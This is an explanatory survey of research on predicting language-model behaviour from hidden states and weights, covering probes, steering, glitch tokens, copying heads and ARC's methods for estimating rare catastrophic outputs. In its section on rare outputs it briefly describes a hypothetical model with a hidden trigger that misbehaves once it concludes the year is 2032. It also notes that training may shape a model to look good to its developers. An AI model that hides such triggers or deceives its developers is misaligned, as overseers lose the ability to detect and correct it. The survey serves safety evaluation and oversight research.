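| Sports | 0.961 | 80%, 87% | 10% | 42% |
| Logical deduction | 0.778 | 78%, 89% | 10% | 36% |

The probe ranked the model's answers perfectly on anachronisms, even though the model was right only 87% of the time. A probe that only recognised the correct answer could not have done this, so this one must also have predicted the model's mistakes. The forecast was weakest on logical deduction, which was also the task where written reasoning improved accuracy most across the five models. This suggests that the models work out part of the answer while writing.

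The last column shows that even an almost perfect forecast can fail if the reasoning changes. The state before the reasoning predicts what the model will answer if left alone, but when the researchers replaced the model's reasoning on anachronisms with a version that pointed to the opposite answer, it usually followed the replacement.

Cox and colleagues also pushed the states along the probe's direction while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, more often than equally strong pushes in random perpendicular directions did. In one example, the model first rejected the claim that Lionel Messi had shot a free throw. After the push, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the claim.

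Another language model classified 200 of the wrong answers that such pushes produced. In 47 cases, the reasoning contained a false statement that supported the new answer. In 108, it contained a false statement and the conclusion also didn't follow. In 40, the statements were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. In those 40 cases, the push must have changed the answer through something other than the content of the written reasoning.

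This experiment doesn't show that the original state determines the answer. The researchers applied the push at every token after the prompt, including those where the model stated its answer, so they may simply have made "yes" or "no" more likely at the end. *Future Lens* changed only one state at one position, which is a cleaner test, but it tested only a few tokens ahead.

### Models that reason at length

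Reasoning models are trained to write long reasoning before they answer, which gives the outcome more chances to change, even from rounding errors alone. A probe's accuracy seems to depend on what it has to predict.

Refusals are fairly predictable. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion weights on harmful and harmless requests. A linear probe on the final-layer state at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and strengthened sharply near its end.

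The researchers compared this with a classifier that used only the first word of the reasoning and did little better than guessing. This baseline is very weak because the first word reveals little about the request. A classifier that read the whole request could have done much better.

Their other experiments suggest that the reasoning rarely changes the decision. They cut off the reasoning after its first fifth and had the model give several final answers from that point. Nearly all the answers to a given request agreed on whether to refuse. Turning the reasoning off left the majority decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request.

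Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, also predicted whether a model would use a tool, such as a search engine, from its hidden state just before it began reasoning. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and at layer 20 the AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on both test sets. Some of these decisions may be easy to predict from the prompt, which lists the available tools and sometimes lists none.

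Esakkiraja and colleagues then pushed the states towards or away from using a tool. At the strongest setting, this reversed 11% to 79% of the decisions made with reasoning, depending on the model, the test set and the direction of the push. Pushing the states along a direction from an unrelated task reversed none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available controlled the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music. After the push, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100. As in the experiment by Cox and colleagues, the push continued while the model was writing, so the results don't isolate the effect of the state before the reasoning.

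Other outcomes develop during the reasoning. Mendi and Bent used Qwen3-8B to decide when to join a conversation. In a version trained to decide directly, a probe could read the decision at the end of the prompt. When the original model reasoned first, a probe could read the decision only during the reasoning. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict with a linear probe, although some signal remains.

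Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. On three of the four tasks, the probe predicted the final answer much less well than it had in the other models. It still reached an AUROC above 0.9 on anachronisms, but pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction hardly ever changed the answer. The researchers suspect that reasoning models depend more on what they write and less on the answer a probe can read beforehand.

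## What single weight matrices reveal before any text is read

A probe needs a forward pass for every question it makes a prediction about. Some other predictions require only the model's weights, and involve examining one matrix or multiplying a few together. These predictions are about what the model can do or tends to do on any text, not how it will answer a particular prompt.

### Too few dimensions for the vocabulary

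The unembedding computes the logits of all V tokens in the vocabulary as weighted sums of the same d numbers in the hidden state, so the model can't set the logits independently. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) reports that d is 2,880 and V is 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The logit vectors this model can produce therefore lie in a 2,880-dimensional subspace of a 201,088-dimensional space. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. It follows from the model's design alone, unlike the low rank that Golowich and colleagues measured across many prompts in trained models.

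Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so a model with V tokens needs only V − 1 dimensions to produce any set of probabilities. The toy model has three tokens and two dimensions, so it can produce any set. But with four tokens in two dimensions, only 12 of the 24 possible rankings of the tokens can occur (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022, *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*). Changing the weights changes which rankings are possible, but not how many.

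### Tokens that can never come first

In some models, a certain token can never rank first, whatever the hidden state. Demeter and others proved in 2020 that this happens to any token whose output vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' output vectors, provided the model adds no biases (fixed numbers) to its logits. For points on a plane, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

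Suppose a model has five tokens with these output vectors:

- east (1, 0)
- west (−1, 0)
- north (0, 1)
- south (0, −1)
- inner (0.2, 0.1)

The first four are the corners of a square, and the fifth lies inside it. Any point inside the square is a weighted average of the corners, with positive weights that add up to one. For the inner token, one such average is

(0.2, 0.1) = 0.45 × (1, 0) + 0.25 × (−1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) + 0.1 × (0, −1)

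Taking the dot product of both sides with any hidden state h turns the vectors into logits:

logit(inner) = 0.45 × logit(east) + 0.25 × logit(west) + 0.2 × logit(north) + 0.1 × logit(south)

An average can't be larger than the largest number in it. It equals the largest only if all four numbers are the same, which here happens only when h is (0, 0). For every other state, at least one of the four outer tokens has a higher logit than the inner one. Even the state (2, 1), which points in the same direction as the inner token, gives that token a logit of 0.5 and "east" a logit of 2. The same argument works in any number of dimensions.

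Greedy decoding would never produce the inner token, although random sampling still could. At (2, 1) its probability is 0.13.

A bias can make such a token rank first. If the model adds 1 to the inner token's logit, that logit is 1.15 at the state (0.5, 0.5), compared with 0.5 for "east" and "north". At (2, 1), the inner token's logit is 1.5, still below the highest logit of 2. With biases, the top token depends on the state's length as well as its direction.

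To test a real model, Grivas and colleagues search for a hidden state that gives a chosen token the highest logit. For each other token, they exclude the half of the space where that token has a higher logit than the chosen one, then use linear programming to determine whether any states remain. This is slow for large vocabularies, so they first try a faster search. They start with the chosen token's output vector as the state, and if another token has the highest logit there, they reflect the state across the boundary where the two tokens' logits are equal. They repeat this up to 2,500 times and run the exact test only on tokens that have still not ranked first.

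A model's output weights can make it impossible for some tokens to be its top prediction, whatever the input. "Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice" found no such tokens in seven language models, including versions of GPT-2 and BERT. It found some in 13 of 143 translation models, all from one family with 512-dimensional hidden states and output biases. Most of the affected tokens were single characters, and only two were recognisable parts of words, "erecti" and most of the Russian word for "preliminary". Both were rare by-products of tokenization, and the models could write the same text with other tokens.

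Xu and colleagues later ran the same code on two more transformer language models and found no such tokens. High dimensionality probably explains much of this, because a point is hard to surround on all sides in hundreds of dimensions. With 10,000 random output vectors, Grivas and colleagues expect no such tokens above about 30 dimensions. Trained vectors are not random, as the 13 translation models show, so each new model still has to be tested. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes how a customer could do this without the weights, by reconstructing the space of possible logits from the model's outputs and using it to find the tokens.

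### Tokens that training hardly touched

Developers usually fix the vocabulary before they train the model, and often build it from different text. Some tokens therefore almost never appear in training, and a model may be unable to repeat them or may respond to them with nonsense. The best known of these "glitch tokens" is " SolidGoldMagikarp". Others are by-products of byte-pair encoding, the usual way of building a vocabulary, which merges short tokens into longer ones and keeps the intermediate pieces. GPT-2, for example, has a token for " TheNitrome", a fragment of " TheNitromeFan".

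*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) uses token vectors to find tokens that appeared rarely or never in training. A token's embedding affects the computation only when the token is in the input. If the token never appears in training, its embedding stays short, or shrinks towards zero under weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all weights slightly at every step.

Output vectors behave differently, because every token gets a logit at every step. If a token is never the correct answer, training only ever lowers its logit, by subtracting a small multiple of the current hidden state from its output vector. All unused tokens go through similar changes, so their output vectors end up pointing in similar directions. Land and Bartolo average the output vectors of tokens that they know to be unused, such as placeholders, and calculate for every other token

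distance = 1 − cosine similarity(the token's output vector, the average unused vector)

A small distance suggests that the model was hardly trained on the token. They use this distance for models that share one matrix between embedding and unembedding, and the length of the embedding for all others. Length would be misleading in GPT-2, which has a shared matrix. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many of GPT-2's long output vectors belong to rare tokens, including glitch tokens.

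These predictions don't require running the model. To check them, Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens in each vocabulary with repetitive prompts that would make the model very likely to produce a normal token. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% on all of these prompts.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 993 | 14 (1%) |
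| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 (3%) |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 (7%) |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 (16%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 (22%) |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 (62%) |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 (83%) |

A model with few bad tokens gets a low rate even if the method works, because Land and Bartolo always tested 2% of tokens. Pythia has few because its developers built the vocabulary from the same data they used for training. Land and Bartolo got a better measure of the method from OLMo v1.7 7B, where they tested nearly the whole vocabulary. Of the 993 most suspicious tokens, 175 failed, compared with 16 of the other 48,582. OLMo's training data is public, so they also counted how often each token occurred in it, and the counts correlated strongly with the measures taken from the weights.

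The method depends on training details that developers often don't publish. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, so the length of its embeddings wasn't useful, and Land and Bartolo had to use the output vectors instead.

### Glitch tokens in newer models

The weights of an open model can also help predict failures in a closed one. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, the open gpt-oss models use an extended version of the vocabulary of GPT-4o and o4-mini. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* uses the gpt-oss embeddings to look for glitch tokens in GPT-5, which shares this vocabulary. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

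A search for short embeddings would have missed that word. The roughly 936 tokens in gpt-oss with very short embeddings are reserved special tokens and stray bytes that ordinary text doesn't contain. A token that occurs a few times in training may have a normal-looking embedding and still cause errors.

Miyashita looked for suspicious tokens in the unembedding of gpt-oss-120b and found one that Chinese, Japanese and Korean users had already reported. This is weak evidence that the method would find unknown ones. Miyashita also listed the tokens that score highest along each of the unembedding's largest singular directions, and argues that these lists can be used to tell what a model is most likely to say. But a list shows only which logits would rise if the hidden state pointed in that direction, not how often it points there. In Gemma-2-2B, the first list consists of words spelled with the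 long s of old books, such as "itſelf". Land and Bartolo had found many under-trained tokens with this letter in the first Gemma models, so these may well be words that Gemma almost never writes.

In the most extensive recent test, *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models on every token in their vocabularies, asking them to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. The models failed at least one task on between 11.9% (Qwen3.8-27B) and 19.5% (Mistral-7B) of tokens. Counting any such failure is a much broader criterion than Land and Bartolo's. They confirmed 462 tokens in Llama 3 70B, while *GlitchPatch* counted 15,878 in Llama 3.1 70B, whose vocabulary is the same size. Some of these failures have little to do with rare tokens, since models are often bad at spelling and counting. Depending on the model, counting was the only task failed on 15% to 29% of the failing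 tokens.

Tang and colleagues then replaced each faulty token with other tokens that spell the same text. This fixed 85% of the failures on average without changing any weights, so in most cases the text was not the problem. For example, a model mistook "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, for a fort-building game until they split the token. They also cite user reports of similar failures in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

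A better vocabulary can prevent some under-trained tokens. *MUTANT* (2025) applied Land and Bartolo's output-vector method to two small Llama models that differed only in the last tenth of their vocabulary. The model that filled that tenth with tokens spanning several words had far fewer under-trained tokens than the one that filled it with more parts of words.

### Reading a copying head

Unusual vectors reveal which tokens a model handles badly, but not what it does with the others. For one attention head, the weights can show this too. When a head attends to a token, it multiplies the vector at that position by a value matrix, which makes it much shorter, and then by an output matrix, which restores its original size. The model adds the result to the state at the current position. Elhage and colleagues put the embedding before these two steps and the unembedding after them:

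effect on logits = unembedding × output matrix × value matrix × embedding

The product is a table with a row and a column for every token. Each entry is the amount one token's logit rises when the head attends fully to another token. If the head gives that token half its attention, the effect is half as large.

Suppose the toy model has a head whose value is a single number v, equal to 2 times the first coordinate of the embedding minus 3 times the second. The output matrix turns v into the vector (v, 0). The output vectors are still (1, 0) for "cup", (0.9, 0.2) for "glass" and (−1, 0) for "car".

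| Token attended to | Embedding | Value | Change in the logits of cup, glass, car |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (1, 0) | 2 | 2, 1.8, −2 |
| glass | (1, 0.2) | 1.4 | 1.4, 1.26, −1.4 |
| car | (0, 1) | −3 | −3, −2.7, 3 |

Each token raises its own logit, so this is a copying head. If the head attends to an earlier "car", the model becomes more likely to write "car" again. The copying is imprecise, since "glass" raises the logit of "cup" slightly more than its own.

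With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarise it by its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the table's diagonal, which contains each token's effect on itself. In the toy example, the only nonzero eigenvalue is 2 + 1.26 + 3 = 6.26. A random matrix would have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues. In a one-layer model with 12 heads and no MLPs, the eigenvalues suggested that 10 heads were mainly copying, and reading the tables led to the same conclusion. The test isn't conclusive, because some tokens can lower their own logits even when all the eigenvalues are positive.

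A second product, which uses the matrices that determine attention, shows which earlier tokens the head attends to from a given current token. Together, the two tables predict specific mistakes. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its attention depends on "keep" and the current word, but its effect on the next word depends only on "keep". Elhage and colleagues often found such pairs of mistakes in the tables, though they didn't measure how much they harm the model's predictions.

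### What the other layers change

In a larger model, a head in a later layer receives embeddings that earlier layers have already added to. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, tested whether the same product is still informative in six models up to the size of Llama 3.1 70B. For each head, they measured how often the table ranks the right answer near the top for pairs such as France and Paris. They then ran the models on prompts like "This is a document about England" and checked which tokens each head promoted.

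In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores from the weights correlated with the heads' actual behaviour at 0.85 for capitals and 0.95 for copying names. The correlation was weaker for some other relations, such as matching products to companies (0.46). For a word's last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the head could attend to the whole prompt and not just the word.

Elhelo and Geva also switched off up to 150 of the heads that scored highest for a task, and compared this with switching off the same number of random heads. The table shows the accuracy of Pythia 12B.

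| Task | All heads on | Predicted heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% |

Examining the weights therefore identified heads that the model needs for these tasks, but the heads are not always specific to one task. Switching off the heads for comparatives also reduced accuracy on other tasks from 92% to 63%. The effects were often smaller in the Llama 3.1 models.

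The method found few such heads in early layers, perhaps because those layers work with information that doesn't correspond to single tokens. It also can't show when a head will attend to a given token. In a two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found heads that continue repeated text. If "Mr Dursley" has already appeared, a second "Mr" makes such a head attend to "Dursley" and copy it. The product of four matrices correctly shows the copying, but the head's matrices alone don't explain why it attends to "Dursley". The embedding of "Dursley" contains no information about the word before it, and a different head, in the first layer, adds that information.

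Including the first head's matrices in the product solves this case, but the number of combinations of heads grows quickly with depth. MLPs are a bigger obstacle because no single matrix product can represent their non-linear step. They hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights, and many heads depend on their outputs. Elhage and colleagues therefore expect that methods that leave out MLPs can explain less than a third of a large model's weights.

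## Estimating average and rare behaviour from weights and an input distribution

MLPs are less of an obstacle to predicting a network's average behaviour, because this doesn't require describing its response to every input. It may be enough to calculate how the distribution of inputs changes as it passes through the layers.

The quantity to estimate is the expected output over a distribution of inputs:

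expected output = sum over all inputs of P(input) × (score of the network's output)

The score can be any number computed from the output. If it is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for all others, its expected value is the probability of a harmful output.

### What sampling costs

The usual method is sampling, which means running the network on N random inputs and averaging the scores. The typical error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √N, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. This formula holds however many possible inputs there are, which makes sampling hard to improve on for common behaviour.

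Rare behaviour takes many more runs to measure than average behaviour. An event with probability p happens once in 1/p runs on average, but there is still a 37% chance of not seeing it in that many runs. Estimating p to within about 10% takes roughly 100/p runs, which is 100 billion forward passes for a one-in-a-billion event.

With too few runs, sampling estimates a rare event's probability less accurately than always guessing zero. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million and we run the model 10,000 times. About 99 times out of 100, we see no event and estimate zero. About one time in 100, we see one event and estimate one in 10,000, which is 100 times too high. The root mean squared error of sampling is ten times the true probability, while the error from always guessing zero equals the true probability.

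Knowing how a network works can reduce the computation needed to estimate the probability of a rare output. ARC gives the example of an output that counts as catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability that all three hold is 10^−18, so sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find one catastrophic output. Estimating the probability of each condition separately and multiplying the results takes only about three million runs.

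*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write a document that leads it to this conclusion. But if three neurons each respond to one detail of the text, someone who found them in the weights could calculate the probability that all three are active at once.

Multiplying probabilities is only valid if the events are independent. Neurons usually aren't, because many of them use the same inputs.

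### One layer by hand

A neuron receives an input z that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output is zero half the time and z otherwise. The mean of the output is 1/√(2π), or 0.399. The mean of the output's square is half that of z², or 0.5, so the output's variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. These values are exact up to rounding and require no samples of z.

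If a second neuron computes ReLU(−z) and the next layer adds the two outputs, the means add up to 0.798. The two neurons are never active together, so the product of their outputs is always zero. Their covariance, which is the mean of the product minus the product of the means, is 0 − 0.399² = −0.159. The variance of a sum includes twice the covariance, so it is 0.363 rather than the 0.682 it would be if the neurons were independent. Direct calculation gives the same variance, because ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|, whose square has a mean of 1, and 1 − 0.798² = 0.363.

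An error in the variance becomes an error in the mean one layer later. Suppose the next neuron subtracts 1 from the sum and applies ReLU again. If we treat its input as normal with mean m and standard deviation s, its mean output is

m × Φ(m/s) + s × φ(m/s)

where φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t and Φ(t) is the area under the curve to the left of t. Here m is 0.798 − 1 = −0.202. The table shows how the estimate improves as we track more about the distribution.

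| What we track | Estimated mean output |
|---|---|
| Means and variances, assuming independence | 0.238 |
| Means, variances and the covariance | 0.153 |
| The same, plus a correction for lopsidedness | 0.165 |
| True value | 0.167 |

Including the covariance removes most of the error. The rest arises because the sum is not normally distributed. It can't fall below zero, but it has a long tail of large values. A correction based on the mean cubed deviation from the mean, which measures this lopsidedness, brings the estimate close to the true value.

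### Following the distribution through many layers

All these quantities are cumulants, a series of numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal.

ARC's researchers introduced a method called cumulant propagation in 2022, which works through a network one layer at a time:

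1. Start with the cumulants of the input. If the inputs are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, all the other cumulants are zero.
2. Apply the layer's weight matrix W. This step is exact. The list of means μ becomes Wμ, the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ, and similar rules hold for higher orders.
3. Apply the non-linear function. This step is approximate. The simplest version that tracks covariances treats each neuron's input as normal and calculates the new mean and variance as above. For ReLU, it multiplies the covariance between two neurons by the probability that each of them is active.
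4. Repeat for every layer. The mean at the end is the estimate.

The covariance rule in step 3 is crude for the two-neuron example. The inputs z and −z have a covariance of −1 and each neuron is active half the time, so the rule gives −0.25 instead of −0.159. The rule is much more accurate when covariances are small, because the terms it leaves out contain squares and higher powers of the covariance. In a random network with n neurons per layer, the covariance between two neurons' inputs is typically about 1/√n, or 0.06 when n is 256.

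Width also helps because each neuron's input is a weighted sum of many other neurons' outputs, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution. The higher cumulants therefore shrink as the network gets wider, and the calculation can stop at a low order without losing much accuracy.

### Results for random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an algorithm that is more efficient than sampling. The algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and estimates its mean output over normally distributed inputs, without running it. The networks studied have only MLP layers, with random weights like those a network has before training.

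Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each to reach a mean squared error of ε², where n is the network's width. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs only about n/ε² operations, so it is faster by a factor of about n. The proof leaves out constant factors and holds for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error. It also requires the non-linear function to be a polynomial, which ReLU is not. In experiments with ReLU, the error still shrank with width as predicted.

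The experiments used networks up to 256 neurons wide. The researchers ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to get reliable reference values. With four hidden layers and a width of 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched its accuracy with less than 1/100 of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold.

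The computation required rises steeply with the order of the cumulants. For the network with four hidden layers, tracking only the means and the average variance takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes, while tracking all the covariances takes about as much as 700.

As the network gets wider, the covariance between two different neurons shrinks, but a neuron's covariance with itself, which is its variance, does not. An approximation that is accurate enough for covariances between different neurons can therefore leave an error in the variances that does not shrink with width. When Wu and colleagues removed the special treatment of such repeated neurons, along with a related correction, the method's error stopped shrinking with width and the method became worse than sampling.

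The advantage over sampling was even larger for rare events. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that gives 1 if a neuron's input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the mean output is a probability. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 forward passes. Its error was under 30% for probabilities of around one in 570,000, where sampling with the same amount of computation is useless. It beat the alternatives down to probabilities of about one in 50 million. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

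One alternative ran the network on random inputs to measure the cumulants just before the threshold, then calculated the probability from them. It came second, which suggests the algorithm estimates these cumulants more accurately than sampling does.

### Depth, clock time and training

Unlike sampling, the algorithm becomes less accurate with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its mean squared error grows as (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width, and K is the highest order of cumulant it tracks. In networks with eight hidden layers of width 256, tracking fourth-order cumulants was already less accurate than sampling. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can increase the error.

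The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithm is also often slower than sampling in wall-clock time. A small share of the operations, written in plain Python, takes up most of that time. The researchers expect a better implementation to fix this.

The most serious limitation is that the networks were untrained. Training can make specific high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that keeps only the low orders would miss them. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a width-8 network to imitate a random width-16 network. This worked, but slightly less well than ordinary training with the same amount of computation, possibly because sampling errors partly cancel from step to step, while a fixed formula can err in the same direction each time.

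### The matching sampling principle

ARC hopes to extend these results to all networks. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture that for every network design there is an estimator with the following property. For any setting of the weights, there is an explanation, no longer than roughly the weights themselves, that allows the estimator to

- finish in the time that sampling would take for 1/ε² runs
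- have a mean squared error no larger than sampling would have with that many runs
- work mechanistically.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is that an estimate may never rely on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes n yes-or-no inputs, a rough argument suggests that its mean output is 0, and 100 test runs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. Without further information, a mechanistic estimate must be 100/2^n, because there is no known reason for the other inputs to behave the same way.

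The explanation supplies such reasons. For example, suppose a circuit with random inputs outputs 1 if "x1 and x2" and "x2 and x3" are both true. Each part is true a quarter of the time, so multiplying their probabilities gives 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 whenever x1, x2 and x3 are all true. The explanation would include the fact that both parts use x2.

Some facts about a network have no deeper reason. A circuit might have 100 inputs but depend on only ten of them, and happen to output 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. Given an explanation that identifies the ten inputs, an estimator would try all 1,024 combinations. If it had time for only half of them, it would do only slightly better than sampling. ARC's general conjecture is therefore only that estimators can match sampling, although ARC expects much better results for trained networks,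 which have a lot of structure.

An explanation could just contain the answer. To prevent this, ARC splits the input into a context and a remainder. The estimator has to give the mean output for a randomly chosen context, using an explanation written without knowing that context. A short explanation can't list the answer for every context.

These explanations are inputs for an algorithm, and people may find them as hard to understand as the weights. (A different approach trains language models to read the weights of other networks.)

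The evidence beyond random MLPs also comes from random problems. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several of these problems, including estimating the share of possible solutions that satisfy a random logical formula. Hilton said in October 2025 that ARC had not shown that the principle holds for realistic transformers.

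### Why exact prediction is hard

Two results from computer science seem to rule out anything so general. The first concerns exact statements about a network. For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only if a and b are both 1, and 1 − a swaps 0 and 1. Combining these operations gives a network that checks whether its input satisfies a chosen logical formula. Deciding whether such a network ever outputs 1 is as hard as deciding whether the formula has a solution, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Calculating the network's exact mean output is at least as hard, since the mean is above zero exactly when a solution exists. Katz and others proved in 2017 that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe no efficient method can solve every case of an NP-complete problem.

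The other result concerns models that write their reasoning step by step and can use that text as working memory. Pérez and others proved in 2019 that an idealised transformer can carry out any computation in this way. A classic theorem rules out any method that predicts the result of every program much faster than running it. So no shortcut can work for everything a language model might compute.

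Neither result contradicts ARC's principle, because it requires only an estimate, not an exact answer. If a formula with 100 variables has a single solution, its mean output is 2^−100, so an estimate of zero is almost perfectly accurate even though it doesn't settle whether a solution exists. The principle also allows the estimator as much time as sampling takes, including the time to run the program. ARC applies the principle even to arbitrary programs, as long as they stop after a million steps. The principle doesn't require accuracy for every context, which ARC considers "too much to ask for".

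Matching sampling is not enough for safety, because an estimate of zero would not help if the single solution were a disastrous input that an attacker could find. The practical value of the principle therefore depends on ARC's further expectation that structure allows much better estimates.

Even if the principle is true and an explanation exists, there may also be no way to find it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), points out that most cryptographers believe a program, including a neural network, could be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method could extract more from it than its inputs and outputs. Analysing the finished weights of such a network could not feasibly reveal the explanation. ARC therefore proposes to follow the training and record each piece of structure as it forms. Under a stronger version of the principle, this would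 take at most a fixed multiple of the computation used for training.

Another difficulty is that nobody can write down the distribution of what people type into a chatbot, so ARC would estimate it from examples. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* argues that this exception is justified because training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, but nothing has shaped the data that way.

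In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director considers it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is not much harder than training the network. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. At present, nobody can predict by mechanistic analysis how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves maths problems drawn at random from a simple distribution, and the only way to find out is to run it.

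### Rare outputs of language models

All the methods tested so far for estimating rare outputs of trained language models run the model, but on far fewer inputs than plain sampling would need. Wu and Hilton (Gabriel Wu, not the Wilson Wu of the 2026 result) set the first benchmark in 2024, for estimating how often a given token would be a model's top prediction. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as tokens from Python code or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters.

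The researchers ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true frequencies, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would almost always have failed to produce a given token.

Two of Wu and Hilton's four methods used importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model predicts "tree" when, and only when, the input contains the word "red", which appears in one of 100,000 inputs. We can run it on inputs where "red" appears half the time, and count each "tree" as 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002 instead of 1. In 100 runs we would see "tree" about 50 times, so the average would be about 50 × 0.00002/100 = 0.00001, which is the true probability. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find the input tokens that raise the target token's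 logit, and made those tokens more common.

The other two methods extrapolated from ordinary runs. The simpler one fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, split each final hidden state into two parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, which a sorting trick made quick to check. The method chooses parts that are uncorrelated but treats them as independent, which is a stronger assumption.

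Importance sampling did best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. But importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the event, which can be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy because hashes behave like random numbers.

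In July 2026, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* showed that the ranking of methods depends on the scoring rule. On the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no trigger and returned zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule is undefined at zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. The new study used a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

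The study also introduced a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event could be split into six stages, with one in ten candidates passing each stage. The method runs the model on ordinary inputs and fits a distribution to the final hidden states. It then draws artificial states from this distribution, keeps those in which the target token is closest to having the highest score, varies them slightly and repeats the selection with a stricter threshold. Testing an artificial state requires only the last normalisation and the unembedding, so these extra steps need no more full forward passes.

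When the score weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer one. When the score penalised underestimates heavily, quadratic logit decomposition beat the new method because quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate. A developer looking for catastrophic failures might prefer that bias, but one who wants to avoid false alarms would not.

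Using artificial states introduces further errors, because the fitted distribution may be wrong in the tails, which matter most here, and some of the states may not correspond to any text. The reference values are also uncertain. At a probability of one in a billion, even 4.3 billion runs produce only about four events, which gives a relative standard error of 48%.

The benchmark is much simpler than the failures that worry developers. Its inputs are strings of independently drawn tokens, each event is the output of a single token, and its models have at most four layers. Hilton said that a practical method would also have to handle long answers and models that run their own programs, an aim he called "scarily ambitious".

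## Language models that read the weights of other networks

Researchers could have a language model read a network's weights and describe in words what the network does. ARC instead plans to produce explanations for an algorithm to use.

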